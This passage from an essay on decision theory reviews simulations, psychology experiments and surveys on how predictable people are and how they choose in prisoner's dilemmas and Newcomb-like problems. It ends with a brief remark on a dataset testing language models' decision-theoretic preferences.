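Topper compared decision theories by letting populations of agents reproduce according to how much they earned. In the main simulation, 10,000 agents played a one-round prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player earned 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned 1. A third of the agents always cooperated, a third always defected, as CDT recommends, and a third followed functional decision theory (FDT). Before choosing, each agent received a signal of the other's type that was right 90 per cent of the time. The FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise.

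In the first generation, FDT agents could expect an average of 6.8, defectors 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. The FDT agents took over in later generations, but they needed a signal that was right about 65 per cent of the time. With a signal of 60 per cent or less, FDT recommended defecting against everyone, and the two theories did equally well. When causalists started with about nine-tenths of the population, FDT agents still came to dominate, but only if a few agents in each generation changed type at random. Without these mutations the proportions stayed roughly the same, because FDT agents were too rare to trust a signal that they had met one another.

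Topper also ran the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, using prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99 per cent of the time. FDT agents, who leave the smaller prize, took over quickly even when the population started as all causalists, again with the help of mutation. With these prizes, leaving the smaller one earns more on average once the predictor's accuracy is above about 53 per cent. FDT quickly came to dominate in three of six runs with random prizes and accuracies.

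These simulations show which types of agent spread, and a causalist has no reason to dispute the result. The signal and the forecast depend on the agent's type, so selection, like Sjölander's policymaker, favours types that bring about good forecasts. The simulations don't settle what an agent should do once the other player has seen the signal.

The choice of competitors also affects the outcome. Topper left out evidentialists, citing evidential decision theory's problems and unpopularity. In the dilemma, they would probably have done about as well as FDT agents, because they too could treat their own choice as evidence about others of their type. With the transparent boxes, they would probably have done no better than causalists. The population also had no mimics, who defect but give off the signal of an FDT agent. With the original settings, a single mimic in the first generation could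 expect to average 7.8, more than any type that took part.

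## Experiments and surveys: how predictable people are and what they choose

Topper chose the 90 per cent rate at which the simulated agents recognised one another. Most of the evidence on how predictable real people are comes from two simple games. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. In both games, a player who chooses at random with equal probabilities breaks even on average whatever the opponent does, but a player who follows a pattern will lose to an opponent who spots it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that rock-paper-scissors has much the same structure as Adversarial Offer, in which the buyer also needs to choose what the other side did not expect.

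### Computers against people

*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites an early machine by D. W. Hagelbarger that won 5,218 of 9,795 plays of matching pennies, or 53.3 per cent. Luck would almost never produce even this small lead over so many plays. The paper's own program beat 27 of 30 volunteers by estimating how many steps ahead each person was thinking. A player at the lowest level expects the opponent to repeat their last move, a player one level up expects the opponent to reason like that, and so on. The program also learned how each person tended to change level after winning or losing.

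Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, paid 52 students according to how well they did over 300 rounds. Their program contained several models, each predicting the next move from a different number of the player's previous moves. It followed whichever model had done best in recent rounds. On average it won about 37 more rounds than it lost, and against one student it won 198 and lost 47.

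The program wins a round when it correctly predicts the player's move. If its wrong predictions lead equally often to draws and losses, a lead of 37 in 300 rounds means that it predicted about 42 per cent of moves, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing. It predicted 66 per cent of the moves made by the student who lost 198 rounds.

Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025) found a smaller edge in a larger study, *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*. They recruited 1,370 people online and analysed the 298 who finished 300 rounds and seemed to be paying attention. On average, these players lost about 15 more rounds than they won, which corresponds to their moves being predicted with about 37 per cent accuracy. The results varied twice as much as they would have if everyone had played at random, so some people are easier to predict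 than others. Probably about three in ten won more rounds than they lost.

Several habits make players' moves predictable. In Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors*, 31 pairs played 480 games each. Just over half the players chose rock most often, and many changed their move between games more often than expected by chance. Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, found that after a loss, players tended to switch to the move their last one would have beaten (from rock to scissors, for example). After a draw, they tended to switch to the move that would have beaten their last one (from rock to paper).

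Not every study finds such habits. In Sundvall and Dyson (2022), *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, people played nearly at random against opponents they could not exploit. But group averages can hide individual patterns. Arai's players also looked close to random on average, and the program still beat most of them.

### How much accuracy the arguments need

A seller in Adversarial Offer can profit from any accuracy above one-half by adjusting the money in the boxes. With Hagelbarger's accuracy of 53.3 per cent, she could put $2.07 in each box she expects the buyer not to choose. A causalist would expect to gain at least 3.5 cents by buying one of the boxes, but the seller would make about 3.3 cents per sale on average.

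To use the figures from rock-paper-scissors, suppose the seller offers three boxes at $1 each and fills every box except the one she expects the buyer to take. At least one box then has at least a two-thirds chance of being full. If a full box holds $1.60, a causalist expects to gain at least 7 cents by buying that box. But a seller who predicts correctly 42 per cent of the time makes about 7 cents per sale on average.

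The other arguments require more accurate predictions, at least with the payoffs their inventors chose. The last column gives the average accuracy of Hagelbarger's machine for choices between two options, and of Wang's program for choices among three.

| Case | Accuracy needed | Accuracy in a similar game |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer, two boxes | Above 50% | 53% |
| Adversarial Offer, three boxes | Above 33.3% | 42% |
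| Two Rooms, for an agent sure that the forecast was a box | Above 65% | 53% |
| Utility Cycle with a $60 fee | Above 73% | 42% |
| Ahmed's Insurance | Above 75% | 53% |

With smaller stakes, real predictors could be accurate enough for some of these examples. In Utility Cycle, a causalist facing a predictor with 42 per cent accuracy would still pay up to about $12 to swap boxes. In Two Rooms, putting $49 in the envelope and $48 in the first room would lower the required accuracy to 52 per cent. So the objection that nobody could predict people well enough works against some of the original examples, but not against the arguments in general.

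A more serious difficulty is that these programs learned from a long series of quick choices by the same person, and a seller who meets a buyer once has no such record. She might instead rely on what most people do. Wang's students chose rock about 35.5 per cent of the time, so a seller who always predicted the most popular of three boxes might be right slightly more often than chance. But a buyer who knew this would take another box and always find it full. In Adversarial Offer, the buyer must believe that the seller is equally reliable whichever box they buy, which is much harder to arrange than good accuracy on average.

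Moerel and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found information about a player's move before the player pressed a button. This doesn't show that the seller could predict a choice the day before, as the seller needs to, because the recordings came from the two seconds in which the player was deciding. The analysis also averaged several games to reduce noise.

### Telling people that they are being predicted

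Warning people that they are being predicted does little to make them less predictable. In *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity*, Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021) had students play 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer that looked for patterns. They told one group how the computer worked and that the way to beat it was to be as random as possible. Four of the 48 students in this group beat the computer, compared with three of the 51 who had received no warning. From a starting score of 100, the warned group finished with an average of 79 and the other group with 76. The computer's predictions were about 41 per cent accurate against both groups.

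The students' moves nevertheless looked random. Wong and colleagues measured how far a compression program could shorten each sequence of moves, and on average the students' sequences were as hard to compress as those from a random-number generator. The computer probably won because it also tracked how people responded to winning and losing, which a list of their moves doesn't show. A causalist who feels unpredictable, and even passes a test of randomness, may still be predictable to someone with more information.

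People do better against a crude predictor. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021), 194 students each played one of eight programs without being told anything about it. Each program exploited a different kind of pattern. The two simplest only counted how often a player repeated a move or shifted to another. Of the 47 students who faced them, 39 won more rounds than they lost, so they must have worked out how to exploit the program. The programs that tracked the most complex patterns won on average. Against the two best of these, only 8 of 46 students won at least as many rounds as they lost. A seller with a simple prediction method could therefore lose money to the buyers she meant to exploit.

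Distraction can also make people easier to predict. Ivan, Banks and colleagues (2018), in *Lose-Shift Responding in Humans Is Promoted by Increased Cognitive Load*, had adults play matching pennies against a program that exploited patterns in their choices. Those who could concentrate rarely fell into the habit of switching after a loss, but the habit was 30 to 40 per cent more common among those who had to count backwards in threes as they played. The groups were small (eight people each in the first experiment), but the effect appeared again in a second version of the task. A seller might therefore do better with distracted buyers.

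None of this helps her against a buyer with a real coin, since the experiments measure only how well people randomise in their heads.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and Newcomb's boxes in the laboratory

Whether people can be exploited also depends on what they choose. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, had 80 students play a series of prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different person. Mutual cooperation paid each player 75 points and mutual defection 30, while a lone defector got 85 and a lone cooperator 25. Sometimes the students learned the other player's choice before making their own. The cooperation rate was 3 per cent when they knew that the other player had defected, 16 per cent when they knew that the other player had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they did not know.

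A selfish causalist would defect in all three situations. A selfish evidentialist would defect if they knew the other player's choice. If they didn't know it, then with these payoffs they would cooperate if they thought the two players were more than 57 per cent likely to choose alike. In about a quarter of the comparisons, a student chose as this evidentialist would, defecting in both known cases and cooperating in the unknown one.

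Shafir and Tversky suggested that people sometimes act as if their choice could influence the other player's, without really believing that it can. They did not conclude that these students accepted EDT. Later results vary. Shu Li and John Taplin (2002) found cooperation rates of 17, 34 and 40 per cent in the same three situations, so not knowing the other player's choice had a much weaker effect.

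Ilan Fischer (2009), in *Friend or Foe*, tested the role of similarity more directly. According to Fischer's theory, people cooperate in a single round when they think the other player is similar enough to them, and how similar depends on the payoffs. The threshold is the same as EDT's, which is 57 per cent for Shafir and Tversky's game. Two experiments supported the theory, which is good evidence that people treat a partner's similarity as a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't settle whether they should.

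Shafir and Tversky also gave students a version of Newcomb's problem. One box held $20, and the other held $250 if a computer program had predicted, from the student's earlier choices, that the student would take only that box. They told the students that the program had been very successful so far. Of those who answered, 65 per cent took one box and the rest took both. When *The Guardian* put the original problem to its readers in 2016, about 54 per cent of more than 31,000 voters chose one box, but the voters were self-selected and had no money at stake.

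Such figures show that many people with no theory to defend find one-boxing reasonable, but they are weaker evidence of why. A participant may take one box because the choice is evidence of a full box, because they suspect the experimenter can still change the contents, or because an extra $20 hardly seems worth any risk. A causalist can accept the last two motives, since a person who believes the contents might still change does not face a true Newcomb problem.

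For data on the alleged counterexamples to CDT, Spencer refers readers to Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, and to studies cited there. The paper's main argument is philosophical, but it matters for interpreting experiments. Eriksson and Rabinowicz argue that the bets people accept do not simply reveal how confident they are, because the offer of a bet can be evidence about the outcome and placing the bet can affect it. For example, someone who is confident of falling asleep by midnight might refuse to bet on it because the excitement would keep them awake. Likewise, a person who declines both boxes in Adversarial Offer may be suspicious of the seller's keenness, so the refusal would not show that they evaluate their options by V.

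### Philosophers and language models

Philosophers are less inclined than Shafir and Tversky's students to take one box. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent favoured two boxes and 31 per cent favoured one, while the rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided. In the 2009 survey the figures were 31 and 21 per cent. Among those who took a side, the share of two-boxers fell from about 60 to 56 per cent, but the surveys drew on different groups of philosophers, so this may not mean that anyone changed their mind. A causalist can explain the difference between philosophers and students by saying that philosophers have thought harder about the problem, and an evidentialist can explain it by saying that they have learned to ignore a sound intuition. We can't tell from either group's choices whether U or V is the right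 quantity to maximise.

Language models are easier to predict than people, since anyone with a copy can rerun them with the same input and random seed. Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, tested models from several companies. Some questions had answers that all decision theorists would accept, while others asked which theory's advice the model preferred. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favour EDT on the others. Those models were much weaker than current ones, so the pattern may have changed. A model may also prefer one box in a written question but act differently when spending someone's money, which is the behaviour a seller with a copy of the model would want to predict.
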